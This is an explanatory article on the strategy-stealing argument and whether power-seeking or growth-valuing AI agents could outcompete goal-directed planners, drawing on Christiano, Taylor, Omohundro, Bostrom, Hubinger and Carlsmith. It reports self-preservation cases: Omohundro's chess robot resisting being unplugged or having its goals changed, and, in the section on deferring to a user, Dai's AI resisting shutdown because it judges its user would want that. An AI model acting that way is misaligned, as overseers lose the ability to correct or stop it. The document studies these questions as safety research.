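# The strategy-stealing argument and whether agents with intrinsic drives can outcompete goal-directed planners

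## The kinds of agent in dispute and what it means for one to dominate

The strategy-stealing argument concerns how artificial agents, and the people who direct them, might compete for influence over the future. It holds that an agent's ultimate aims should not put it at a disadvantage, because a capable agent can copy whatever strategy gains influence and decide afterwards how to use that influence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the idea as an explicit assumption about humans competing with AI systems. Critics answer that some agents may have an advantage that others cannot gain by copying them, either because they want power, growth or knowledge for its own sake or because they act on impulse without planning.

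Suppose three artificial agents compete for the same steel, energy and computing hardware, and each starts with a third of the total. The paperclip maker wants as many paperclips as possible, and it gathers resources because more steel and machinery will eventually mean more paperclips. The grower plans just as skilfully but wants growth itself, and has no use in mind for what it collects. The hoarder takes anything unclaimed that it comes across, without planning.

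These agents might look the same to an observer for a long time, since all of them would be collecting steel. The dispute is about the situations where their behaviour differs, and whether the difference puts the paperclip maker at a disadvantage.

### Goals, planning and drives

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. Acquiring steel is an instrumental goal for the paperclip maker, while accumulating resources is the final goal for the grower.

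Both are consequentialist agents, meaning that they choose actions by forecasting outcomes and ranking them. The term doesn't imply a moral theory here. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of a paperclip maximiser deciding whether to improve its own intelligence. The agent forecasts how many paperclips would result if it did and if it didn't, then chooses the option that leads to more. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does the same thing, but only within the game. People plan across domains, as when a player chooses a move to help win a tournament, intending to spend the prize money on a car they can drive to buy milk.

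The hoarder does none of this, though it may appear to. Arbital uses the term "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that reliably bring about some result without forecasting it. A rat that has learned a maze may repeat the turns that led to food last time, which works well as long as the maze doesn't change.

The grower and the hoarder each have a non-instrumental drive, which is a motivation to do or have something whether or not it serves a further goal. Their drives are quite different, though. The grower has a final value on means: the object of its drive is something normally useful, such as power, growth or knowledge, and it may pursue that object with full planning. The hoarder has an urge, a drive that triggers behaviour without a forecast of the consequences. Two imaginary tests separate the agents:

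| Agent | More steel can no longer become paperclips | Taking this steel springs a trap that loses twice as much tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | Stops, unless the steel has some other use, such as guarding the paperclips it has | Leaves it |
| Grower | Carries on | Leaves it |
| Hoarder | Carries on | Takes it |

Psychologists run something close to the useless-steel test on animals. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets away from the lever and pairs them with an injection that makes it ill, so that it no longer wants them. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets. If the rat presses less, it had been pressing because it wanted the pellets, but if it keeps pressing for food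 it would refuse to eat, it has a habit, which amounts to a learned urge.

The same action can be habitual or goal-directed depending on how the animal learned it. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats that could earn a pellet during every tone formed a habit, whereas rats that could earn one during only half of the tones kept pressing in order to get the pellet. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters using this test can mistake planned action for habit if they fail to make the outcome properly unwanted.

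Something like the hoarder exists in nature. Coal tits are small birds that hide food in scattered places and come back for it later. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* (O’Hagan, Donley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them with peanut crumbs soaked in either water or bitter quinine. On average the birds finished 71% of the plain crumbs they picked up and only 22% of the bitter ones, so they could taste the difference. They still hid 45% of the bitter crumbs, and they were just as likely to hide an uneaten bitter crumb as an uneaten plain one. The researchers call the decision to hoard compulsive and automatic.

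That may be a little strong, because taste did make some difference when the team repeated the study with larger pieces and six birds. The birds hid 89% of the plain pieces they had not eaten and 64% of the bitter ones. When they returned half an hour later to a room with no other food, they ate some of the bitter peanuts, so storing them may be reasonable if the alternative is having nothing to eat.

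The distinction between the two drives matters because they threaten different claims. If the grower beats the paperclip maker, then final goals do affect how well an agent competes. This result would not count against planning, since both agents plan. The worrying version of the grower is a power-maximising agent, whose final goal is to grow and acquire resources as fast as possible; the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like". If the hoarder wins, the problem is planning itself. That outcome is easiest to imagine among bounded agents, which have limited computation, memory or information and therefore cannot plan perfectly. Every forecast they make uses up scarce resources. Bouton suggests that habits help by freeing working memory for other things.

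### Why the paperclip maker gathers resources at all

The paperclip maker's goal does not include power, so the claim that it would compete needs an argument. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard illustration is a robot that wants only to win games of chess. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get money. A better search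 algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself early. It also has a reason to resist an owner who wants it to enjoy checkers too, since it would then play less chess.

The name "drives" is misleading here, because *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes them as instrumental subgoals, and calls them drives only because they appear in such a wide variety of systems. They are the paperclip maker's reasons for gathering steel, not the hoarder's impulse to grab it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on what advanced AI would want, objects to the word because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so is useful for almost anything else they want.

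In Bostrom's version of the thesis, a means is convergent if having it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

All of these reasons hold only while the means is worth more to the agent than what it gives up to get it. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a good rock, fixes itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain because intelligence is no longer useful to it. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would presumably have kept the brain. The critics' argument starts from this difference, since the paperclip maker will at some point stop gathering resources and the grower will not.

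Bostrom argues that for a superintelligence without rivals, that point could be very far off. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really were 32. This holds only if resources are easy to acquire and the agent has nothing better to do, but under those conditions an agent with a modest final goal would seek resources much as one with an ambitious goal would. Bostrom is more cautious about competition between agents with similar powers, where he says strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understands. A contest between the paperclip maker and the grower is such a case.

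The mathematics runs into the same limit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions and give an agent a utility function (a numerical score for how much it likes each state of the world) that adds up over them:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ has the same value whatever happens there. Suppose a plan gathers no resources from such a region, but the region offers what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a course of action that brings in resources and eventually recovers any it used. Solar panels, for example, eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them. If the original plan leaves enough resources idle to start the cheap lunch, the agent can add it to the plan and score at least as high as before.

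The words "at least" matter here because the paperclip maker gains from the extra resources only if it can use them elsewhere, whereas the grower counts them as a gain immediately. The model also contains only one planner, so it cannot show what happens when another agent is racing for the same region.

More recent writers are less confident about how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random, and treats a goal as convergent, roughly, if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. Power is convergent in this sense under several definitions of power. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations knowing that power is useful does not help predict the agent's choice. The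 prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Other philosophers, including Gallow and Thorstad, doubt that anyone has made a good case for convergent power-seeking.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, including one as pointless as the grower's. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his examples include a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and critics doubt that intelligent agents would keep such goals. If the thesis is right,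 it is fair to compare a paperclip maker and a grower of equal skill, because their different goals need not make one a better planner than the other.

### What "consequentialists dominate" can mean

In this debate, an agent dominates if it ends with a larger share of influence than it started with. For example, the paperclip maker dominates if it begins with a third of the resources and finishes with half. In game theory, a "dominant strategy" is instead an option that does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do.

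People who say that consequentialists dominate may mean any of three things. The first is that planners win a contest between agents that already exist. The second is that selection favours planners, so they fill the population over many generations of copying and dying out. The third is that developers will end up building planners, regardless of which agents would win a contest.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gives an argument that bears on both contest and selection. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere it likes better, and a rival can charge it for every leg of the trip. Economic competitors and competing species both exploit weaknesses like this, which pushes the survivors towards consistent, rational behaviour. Omohundro adds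 that markets and evolution select against only the mistakes that someone is currently exploiting, while an AI that redesigns itself could look for all of them in advance.

Philosophers and AI researchers still argue over how strong this pressure is. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that it pushes advanced AI towards pursuing goals, against the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that it does not. Bostrom points out that an agent which never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by leaving its inconsistencies alone, and saves itself some thinking. Even at full strength, the pressure would affect the hoarder but not the grower, because always wanting more of everything is a consistent preference.

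Tarsney expects developers to choose increasingly agentic systems for economic reasons, since an AI that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. Planning is also harder to leave out than it sounds. Arbital notes, for example, that many proposals for using an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, involve asking it for a plan that humans then carry out.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Natural selection eventually produced human planners, but it also produced hoarders such as the coal tit. Human motives evolved in a world without birth control, so a motive's spread then does not show that it would win a contest now. Planners could also win every contest with hoarders and still become less common over the generations if hoarders take fewer resources to copy. If a developer built a million planning agents and kept every one under tight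 control, planners would be widespread but the developer would hold the influence.

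## How the strategy-stealing argument works

The argument takes its name from a proof about board games that the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, used a related idea to work out how much power a group of players can keep when they outnumber their rivals. Christiano then asked what would have to be true for her result to apply to humans and AI systems.

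### The proof in Hex

Hex is a game for two players on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually eleven along each side. Each player has two opposite sides of the board and tries to join them with an unbroken chain of stones. The players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and stones never move once placed. When the board is full, exactly one player always has a chain, so a draw is impossible.

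It follows that one player must have a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does. The mathematician John Nash showed around 1949 that it is the first player. He supposed that the second player had one instead. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if she were moving second. If the strategy called for a cell she had already filled, she would place a stone somewhere else and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so she would win. The two players can't both win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

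The proof doesn't identify the first player's winning strategy, so players on a full-sized board still have to find good moves themselves. By 2013, computer searches had solved every opening move on a nine-by-nine board but only one on a ten-by-ten board.

The word "stealing" is slightly misleading. The first player uses a strategy her opponent could have used. She doesn't watch her opponent and copy the moves, which would leave her a move behind.

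The proof works only if both players have the same options and an extra move is harmless. It fails in chess, where having to move sometimes makes a player's position worse. It also fails in modern Go, where the second player starts with extra points to make up for moving later.

### Taylor's argument about coalitions

Taylor's post *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* deals with games in which many players act at once. Each player chooses an action, and the game divides one unit of something valuable, such as power, among them. No share can be negative. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares. The shares may also depend on some fact about the environment that the players don't know.

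Suppose that 100 equal players compete in such a game, and one of them opposes the other 99. Standard game theory shows how much the 99 can keep. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same strategy, though that strategy may involve choosing at random. Since they all behave alike and the shares add up to 1, each expects 1/100. If the lone player now switches to some other strategy, its expected share s₁ can't rise above 1/100, because that is what equilibrium means. The total is still 1, so the others keep

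s₂ + s₃ + … + s₁₀₀ = 1 − s₁ ≥ 99/100.

In Taylor's own proof, the 99 learn the lone player's policy instead of using an equilibrium. That policy may be a random mixture of actions, and each of the 99 independently draws an action from it. All 100 players then behave alike, so each expects 1/100 and the 99 together expect 99/100. More generally, for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. To do this, it divides itself into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and every group copies that side's policy.

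The two proofs require the 99 to know different things. To calculate the equilibrium, they must understand the game well, including how likely each possible environment is, but they don't need to know what the lone player is planning. To use Taylor's method, they must know the lone player's policy but can be ignorant about the environment. If the lone player buys coal mines because it understands fuel prices better than anyone else, the others can buy coal mines too without knowing why. This interested Taylor because she was looking for a way for a large majority of AI systems aligned with human values to keep most of the available power without starting with good beliefs about how the world works.

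Both guarantees are about averages. A game in which one player, chosen at random, gets everything would satisfy them, and the 99 would still have a 1% chance of ending up with nothing.

Real contests may not meet the conditions of the proofs. Symmetry is the hardest condition to meet, because a player's best action usually depends on where it is and what it already has. If the paperclip maker owns a mine and the grower owns a port, neither can simply copy the other. Taylor suggests treating an action as a general method for turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. She adds that it isn't obvious how to interpret a rival's behaviour as such a method.

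The argument also requires the total amount of resources to be fixed. Suppose ordinary play would give each of the 100 players one tonne of steel, but the lone player starts a fire that leaves it with 0.8 tonnes and the other 99 with 39.2 tonnes between them. The lone player has lost steel, but its share has risen from 1% to 2%. By the definition of dominance used here, it is better off, even though nobody could copy its strategy without making everyone poorer.

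Finally, the majority has to play as a coalition. In the equilibrium proof, the 99 don't need to communicate during the game, but each must keep to the agreed strategy, and none may secretly join the other side. An equilibrium protects the group if one player changes strategy, but may not if two change together.

A five-player game shows how coordination can win a group more than its proportional share. Each player puts a dollar into a pot and chooses red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour share the pot, and everyone gets their money back if all five choose the same colour. If all five choose by flipping a coin, no player can raise their expected winnings by changing strategy alone. But two players can agree that one will take red and the other blue. If the other three keep flipping coins, the pair wins 62.5% of the pot on average, despite being 40% of the players.

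The three can improve on this by copying the pair. One takes red, another takes blue, and the third is left over. Whichever colour the third picks becomes the more popular one, so that player wins nothing and the two sides split the pot equally. Three players out of five therefore get only half the money and have no way to get more. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that her theorem can't be strengthened, because in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players can't get more than half. Leftover players matter much less when the opposing side is small. A coalition of 97 facing three opponents can form 32 groups of three with one left over, which guarantees it 32/33 of the total, or just under 97%.

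Allies who can communicate may do better than this. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games in which all the other players unite against player 1. With partial communication, the allies do at least as well as they would at the symmetric equilibrium, and with full communication they do at least as well as with partial communication.

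In some games a majority can take nearly everything. In Taylor's example, each player picks a number, and the prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. If there are 1,000 numbers and 51 of 100 players secretly agree on one at random, the other 49 can only guess, and the majority expects at least 99.9% of the prize. So no strategy guarantees a minority its fair share in every symmetric game. But the majority's advantage here depends on keeping its number secret, and Taylor thinks a small group could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her copying method doesn't rely on such secrets, and each group within the majority needs only as much internal coordination as the rival already has.

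### Christiano's assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what humans want, controls the other 1%. One might hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would eventually go to things humans like. Taylor's result would support this hope if humanity could split into 99 groups that each gained influence as effectively as the AI did.

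Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money in a bank but not with a warehouse full of paperclips. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, while the AI may have known from the start.

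Christiano's reason for finding this plausible starts with a rough picture of the long-run future, which depends on what is physically possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. People alive today can't do much about what is possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars. They could reach more of those stars by colonising space sooner, but Christiano thinks the gain would be small, because our decisions might change the schedule by decades while astronomical events take millions of millennia. Unless people cause their own extinction, then, their choices matter mainly by giving some preferences more influence than others, and one of the main ways to gain influence is to control resources.

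Gathering resources looks easy to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does and send the money to a different bank account.

An unsigned blog post, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, uses investment funds to show why strategy stealing matters. If you accidentally give half your $100 to a rival who triples its money every year while you only double yours, the rival will hold about 88% of the combined wealth after five years and 98% after ten. Even a small difference in growth rates would eventually leave you with almost none of it. But suppose a fund with a million dollars loses $100,000 to a competitor. It can divide the remaining $900,000 into nine equal funds and have each invest as the competitor does. All ten should then earn about the same on average, so the original owner keeps about 90% of the total.

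The blog post adds that other agents need to copy only some of a rival's strategies. An AI that spends a tenth of the world's resources on making paperclips has wasted that tenth, but the paperclips don't help it take more. The danger comes from strategies that increase its power, and these are the ones other agents would have a reason to copy.

Some ways of gaining influence work by helping other people. For instance, someone might prefer to do business with people who share her values, so that the group grows richer. Christiano points out that another person can do the same if his values are at least as common as hers. If his values are rarer, he will have fewer people to work with, so a minority can't always copy a majority's strategies.

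Other strategies may be impossible to copy because they gain something other than flexible influence. Christiano's example is a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre might advance one set of values and be no use to any other. A group might avoid this problem by keeping the option to set up a different parliament, though he isn't sure that would be enough.

Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption, and says in his conclusion that it isn't really true. He thinks it is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people then examine the exceptions. If it holds, AI developers only need to build an AI that lets people compete for influence as well as an unaligned AI could, rather than one that knows what humanity ultimately wants. He also expects a large human majority to have better options than copying a minority's strategy, because it could stop the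 minority from doing something harmful.

In a poll attached to Christiano's post, 18 of the 23 respondents gave the assumption less than a 50% chance of being a good enough approximation, and the median answer was 28%. The sample was small and self-selected, so the poll doesn't measure expert opinion in general. Shah agreed in a comment that humans would probably keep 99% of the resources if they already had 99%, had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. But he questioned how the world would get there, since he usually worries about scenarios in which developers fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway.

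### Where the assumption breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorts most of them by cause: some goals are easier to pursue than others, the total is not fixed, or people care about things besides long-term influence.

Christiano thinks the argument's most important failure concerns AI alignment. If every sufficiently intelligent AI wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who like paperclips and a useless one for everybody else. Institutions raise a similar problem if large groups of people pursue measurable short-term targets much more effectively than other goals. Agents with simple, explicit values might also compromise and act together more easily, whereas humans who only want to keep their options open would have to negotiate over how to govern whatever they built. Simple values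 may also be more persuasive, and Christiano imagines a world where an ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" wins converts more easily than subtler ideas do.

When the total isn't fixed, an agent may gain by threatening to destroy things or by taking risks that others won't accept. Finnveden adds that small groups can benefit from the caution of larger ones. A group with 1% of the resources has little reason to spend them on preventing human extinction, but it benefits just as much if the groups with the other 99% do so.

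People also want to stay alive and to keep talking to one another, and both wishes leave them open to attack. If an AI's instructions amount to "do whatever Paul wants", a rival can interfere with it by manipulating Paul. He could protect himself by cutting off nearly all contact with other people, but he might not be willing to. People also use most of their resources for things other than gaining long-term influence. If an AI with 1% of all resources devotes all of them to long-term influence, and humans devote a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total effort.

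Two items fall outside Finnveden's grouping. One is the possibility that our world is a simulation, which Christiano thinks could make the best strategy very strange without clearly favouring anyone. The other is that values change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with detailed wishes for the future had almost no way to make sure his descendants carried them out, but one who trusted later generations to decide for themselves only had to wait. Christiano considers this the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. He isn't very worried about it now, partly because he is inclined to let his own successors decide for themselves.

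Most of these are disadvantages of being human, or of serving humans, and would not affect the paperclip maker. It already has a simple goal, and it doesn't need to keep anyone alive to find out what it wants. So the reasons why people might lose to an AI don't show that an agent that values power only as a means will lose to one that values it for its own sake. The exception is the disadvantage of caring about something besides influence, since the paperclip maker will eventually want to turn its steel into paperclips.

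### The problem of deferring to a user

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of Christiano's post, raised a problem that the list didn't cover. Christiano had argued elsewhere for corrigible AI systems, which roughly means systems that let people correct them and stay in control. Dai saw a conflict between this and competing effectively. Humans make mistakes, including failing to understand complex or subtle strategies. An AI that defers to its user can't copy a strategy the user can't understand, so it will lose to an unaligned AI that doesn't have to explain itself.

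Dai compared the situation to a chess game against a superhuman program. A human player may notice that the program is getting better positions but have no idea how to respond. The only remedy is to let another program that plays directly to win make every decision, which means the player no longer directs the game.

Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the rival had used to find its strategy, rather than observing the rival and copying what it does. Dai objected that this couldn't be literally true, because the unaligned AI finds its strategy by planning for a long-term goal of its own, and a deferential AI has no such goal. Christiano agreed that his AI would not borrow the rival's goal. It would look for a plan to acquire flexible influence, and he assumed that good plans for shaping the distant future can be turned into plans of that kind. Even an AI that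 understood nothing about its user's values could look for strategies that are useful for many long-term goals.

They also disagreed about what it means for an AI to follow its user's short-term wishes. Dai pointed to Christiano's earlier writing, which described an AI that learns its user wants to arrange a Tuesday appointment without inconveniencing anyone. An AI limited to wishes like that would never discover that some distant mineral deposit was worth securing. Christiano answered that the earlier examples concerned one component of the training process, not the finished system. A user could ask the finished system to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". It would then follow the wishes the user would have after careful thought, and would gather resources whose value the user hadn't yet recognised.

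With this reply, the user no longer needs to understand every strategy, but the AI has more freedom to decide what the user really wants. Dai described an AI that concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would prefer on reflection to leave it running. Such an AI would resist if the user tried to shut it down. Christiano accepted that people's considered preferences might favour an AI that isn't corrigible, and suggested that developers may want to insist on corrigibility anyway as a safeguard. He eventually left the discussion, saying that he might be skipping steps or missing something, and the two never agreed.

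The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes between understanding a strategy and being able to carry it out. A fund might not know how its competitor makes money, because the competitor keeps its methods secret. Or it might know that the competitor has trained a machine-learning model on old market data, but have no engineers who could do the same. Detailed information and skill can each make up for a lack of the other. A fund that obtained the competitor's code and data could run the model without knowing how to build it, and very competent investors may need no instruction beyond "make money". On this view, research into how AI systems reason could help humans compete by revealing strategies in a form people can use.

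Dai's objection applies to any agent that needs someone less capable to approve its plans. The paperclip maker doesn't need anyone's approval, so it wouldn't lose to the grower for this reason, though it could lose for others.

### One AI serving many goals

In his 2020 post *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applies the idea to a single AI, or a single procedure for training AIs, rather than to Christiano's world of several competing groups. His version depends on whether the AI or procedure is equally good at serving different goals.

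To compare performance on different goals he needs a common scale. Imagine listing all the actions an AI might take and ranking them by how well they serve some goal U. An AI that chooses at random from the best half of the list is a weak optimiser, while one that chooses from the best thousandth is much stronger. For an AI called M, Hubinger finds the smallest fraction q* for which picking at random from the top q* of the list would do at least as well as M does. He then defines its optimisation power as

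opt(M, U) = −log₂ q*.

The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the fraction of actions the AI is choosing from, so ten bits corresponds to roughly the best thousandth. The score measures how selective the AI is, not how much it achieves, so it can be used to compare easy goals with hard ones. The calculation gives more weight to simple courses of action than to complicated ones, so an AI also scores higher for a goal that only complicated behaviour can achieve.

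A training procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing, in Hubinger's sense, if this number has a small standard deviation across all the goals that people might want to train an AI to pursue. A procedure would fail this test by a wide margin if it produced an AI with 20 bits of optimisation power when the goal was profit, but only 5 bits when the goal was to leave the world in a good state. The first AI would choose from about the best millionth of its options, and the second from the best 1/32.

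He illustrates the danger with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and other people to be happy. Suppose he has an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever he asks but is much better at making money than at anything else. He might give it a great deal of power to increase profits, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. He might even feel forced to if Google's competitors were using similar systems. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner, and even if there were only one AI.

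Hubinger's definition has some technical difficulties. One commenter on his post noted that a training method might have to store a description of the goal inside the AI, and long descriptions would distort the comparison unless the formula corrected for their length. The choice of goals on the list also matters, since no procedure is likely to be equally good at every possible goal.

This version of the idea suggests another way the grower could beat the paperclip maker. Hubinger thinks that current training methods work better for goals that are easy to measure, as the amount of steel or money an agent holds very much is. Developers might therefore end up with growers that are more capable than their other AI systems. But this advantage would come from how well the training worked. Paperclips are about as easy to count as steel, and if the paperclip maker were equally easy to train, this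 would give no reason to expect it to lose.

### What the argument needs from an agent

All of these versions first require an agent to have a goal that future influence would serve, but the agent doesn't need to want influence for its own sake. The paperclip maker has such a goal as long as more power later will mean more paperclips. An agent that cared only about how many paperclips existed at midnight tonight would have no reason to copy a strategy whose benefits came next year.

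The agent must also be able to find the strategy or copy it from someone else. In Hex, the first player gains nothing from knowing that a winning strategy exists if she can't work out the moves. The hoarder is worse off, because it makes no forecasts and so can't tell a good strategy from a bad one. Planners with limited time and memory might recognise a good strategy when they see it used, but be too slow to find it themselves, or find it only after a rival has taken the best mine.

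An agent that knows the winning strategy must also be willing to carry it out, and the strategy may require it to do something it objects to or give up something it values now. The people on Christiano's list could protect themselves from manipulation by avoiding conversation, but many of them would refuse to do so. A paperclip maker that wants as many paperclips as possible in the end would melt down its existing stock if the steel could build a factory. One that is attached to the paperclips it already owns would keep them and be slower to build a factory.

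## Agents that value growth or power for its own sake

Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* gives the strongest argument that agents that value growth for its own sake can outcompete others. In the July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values, such as concern for the weak, can survive competition with agents that care only about growing. His reasoning applies equally to an agent that wants to make paperclips, or to any other agent that wants resources for some further purpose.

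Carlsmith begins by setting human weakness aside. If you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard does the work, but for the sake of what you value. People who could never compete as workers or soldiers might likewise see their values prevail if AI systems worked on their behalf. Carlsmith also supposes that developers have solved alignment, so that pointing an AI at a good goal is no harder than pointing it at a bad one. Under these assumptions, any remaining disadvantage must come from the goal itself.

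### Burning galaxies for speed

Carlsmith imagines several agents racing to colonise the universe. When a power-maximising agent reaches a new galaxy, it burns all of it as fast as possible, because this gets it to the next galaxy 1% faster. A paperclip-maximising agent would hate to do this, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. If speed decides who gets everything else, the power-maximising agent has a strategy that the paperclip-maximising agent understands but doesn't want to copy.

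Carlsmith says he doesn't know whether physics allows such a trade. Some calculations by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggest that it might. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilisation that can convert matter perfectly into energy. It makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to propel them. Their speed is then

v = c√(1 − f²),

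where c is the speed of light. A civilisation that makes a tenth of its resources into probes can launch them at 99.5% of the speed of light. If it cuts this to a hundredth, the probes travel about half a percent faster, but there are only a tenth as many of them. Near the speed of light, then, small gains in speed are extremely expensive.

The paperclip maker might still burn its galaxies if it stood to gain enough. Suppose it and the grower each hold ten galaxies, and an unclaimed cluster lies halfway between them. Either can burn all ten of its galaxies to get there first. If both do, each has an even chance of winning the cluster. The grower counts burning as a gain, so it always burns. The paperclip maker wants to end up with as many galaxies as possible.

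| Galaxies in the cluster | Paperclip maker's best choice | Paperclip maker ends with | Grower ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Keep its ten | 10 | 8 |
| 15 | Keep its ten | 10 | 15 |
| 40 | Burn its ten | 20 on average | 20 on average |

The grower comes out ahead only if the cluster contains between 10 and 20 galaxies. In a smaller cluster, the grower burns more than it gains, and in a larger one, the paperclip maker burns its galaxies too. The early races in a long expansion would resemble the last row, because each new galaxy would lead to many others. The two agents would begin to behave differently only when there was little left to claim.

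This limits how far the grower can pull ahead, but the paperclip maker still loses a lot. In the last row, it keeps half of what remains after both sides have used up everything they started with. Strategy-stealing can preserve an agent's share of the universe even when most of the universe is destroyed.

### Why a treaty wouldn't help

This kind of waste also occurs between agents who both hate it. If the paperclip maker were racing a staple maker for the cluster of 40, each might burn its ten galaxies and end up with the same even chance as if neither had burned anything. Both would prefer a treaty. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Arms races are another example, since both countries would often rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else.

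The usual remedy is an agreement to coordinate, which all the parties want to succeed. Carlsmith admits that coordinating is harder than it sounds, but he is fairly optimistic, partly because better technology may help agents make promises that others can trust.

A treaty with the grower would be different, because it would require the grower to give up what it wants. Carlsmith compares the grower to a program that always betrays its partner in a game. You gain nothing by cooperating, because your cooperation won't change what the program does. An arms race with the grower would be just as hard to stop, since it would gladly build more weapons. Carlsmith thinks that *Meditations on Moloch*, a well-known essay on destructive competition, doesn't distinguish clearly enough between these two problems.

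The argument depends on what the grower wants. Carlsmith describes agents that want to grow and *consume* resources as fast as possible. An agent that wanted to *hold* as many galaxies as possible would regret burning one. In the race for the cluster, it would make the same choices as the paperclip maker and welcome the same treaty. An agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake might not want to burn anything either, unless burning taught it something. So an agent that values means for their own sake is impossible to bargain with only if it also values the wasteful part of the process.

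### Never spending anything

The grower might also win without burning anything, simply because it never stops reinvesting. Suppose, again for illustration, that two agents start with equal resources, which earn 5% in each period. The grower reinvests all of its returns. The paperclip maker spends a tenth of its returns on paperclips and therefore grows by only 4.5%. After 500 periods the ratio between them is

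(1.05 / 1.045)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10.9.

The grower is now about 11 times larger and holds nearly 92% of the total.

But a good planner has no reason to make paperclips along the way. It could reinvest everything for 500 periods, keep up with the grower throughout, and make its paperclips at the end. It could then make almost ten times as many as the agent that had spent a little in every period, even counting the paperclips that agent had already made.

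Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) makes this argument for final goals in general, six years before he stated the strategy-stealing assumption. He concludes that natural selection among agents who plan ahead favours patience rather than selfishness. For example, patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own most of the wealth.

The reply works only for agents that can wait. An impatient paperclip maker will spend its money now and fall behind, but growers may be impatient too. An agent that wants to grow "as fast as possible" might choose whatever produces the most growth today, even if this leaves it smaller in a century.

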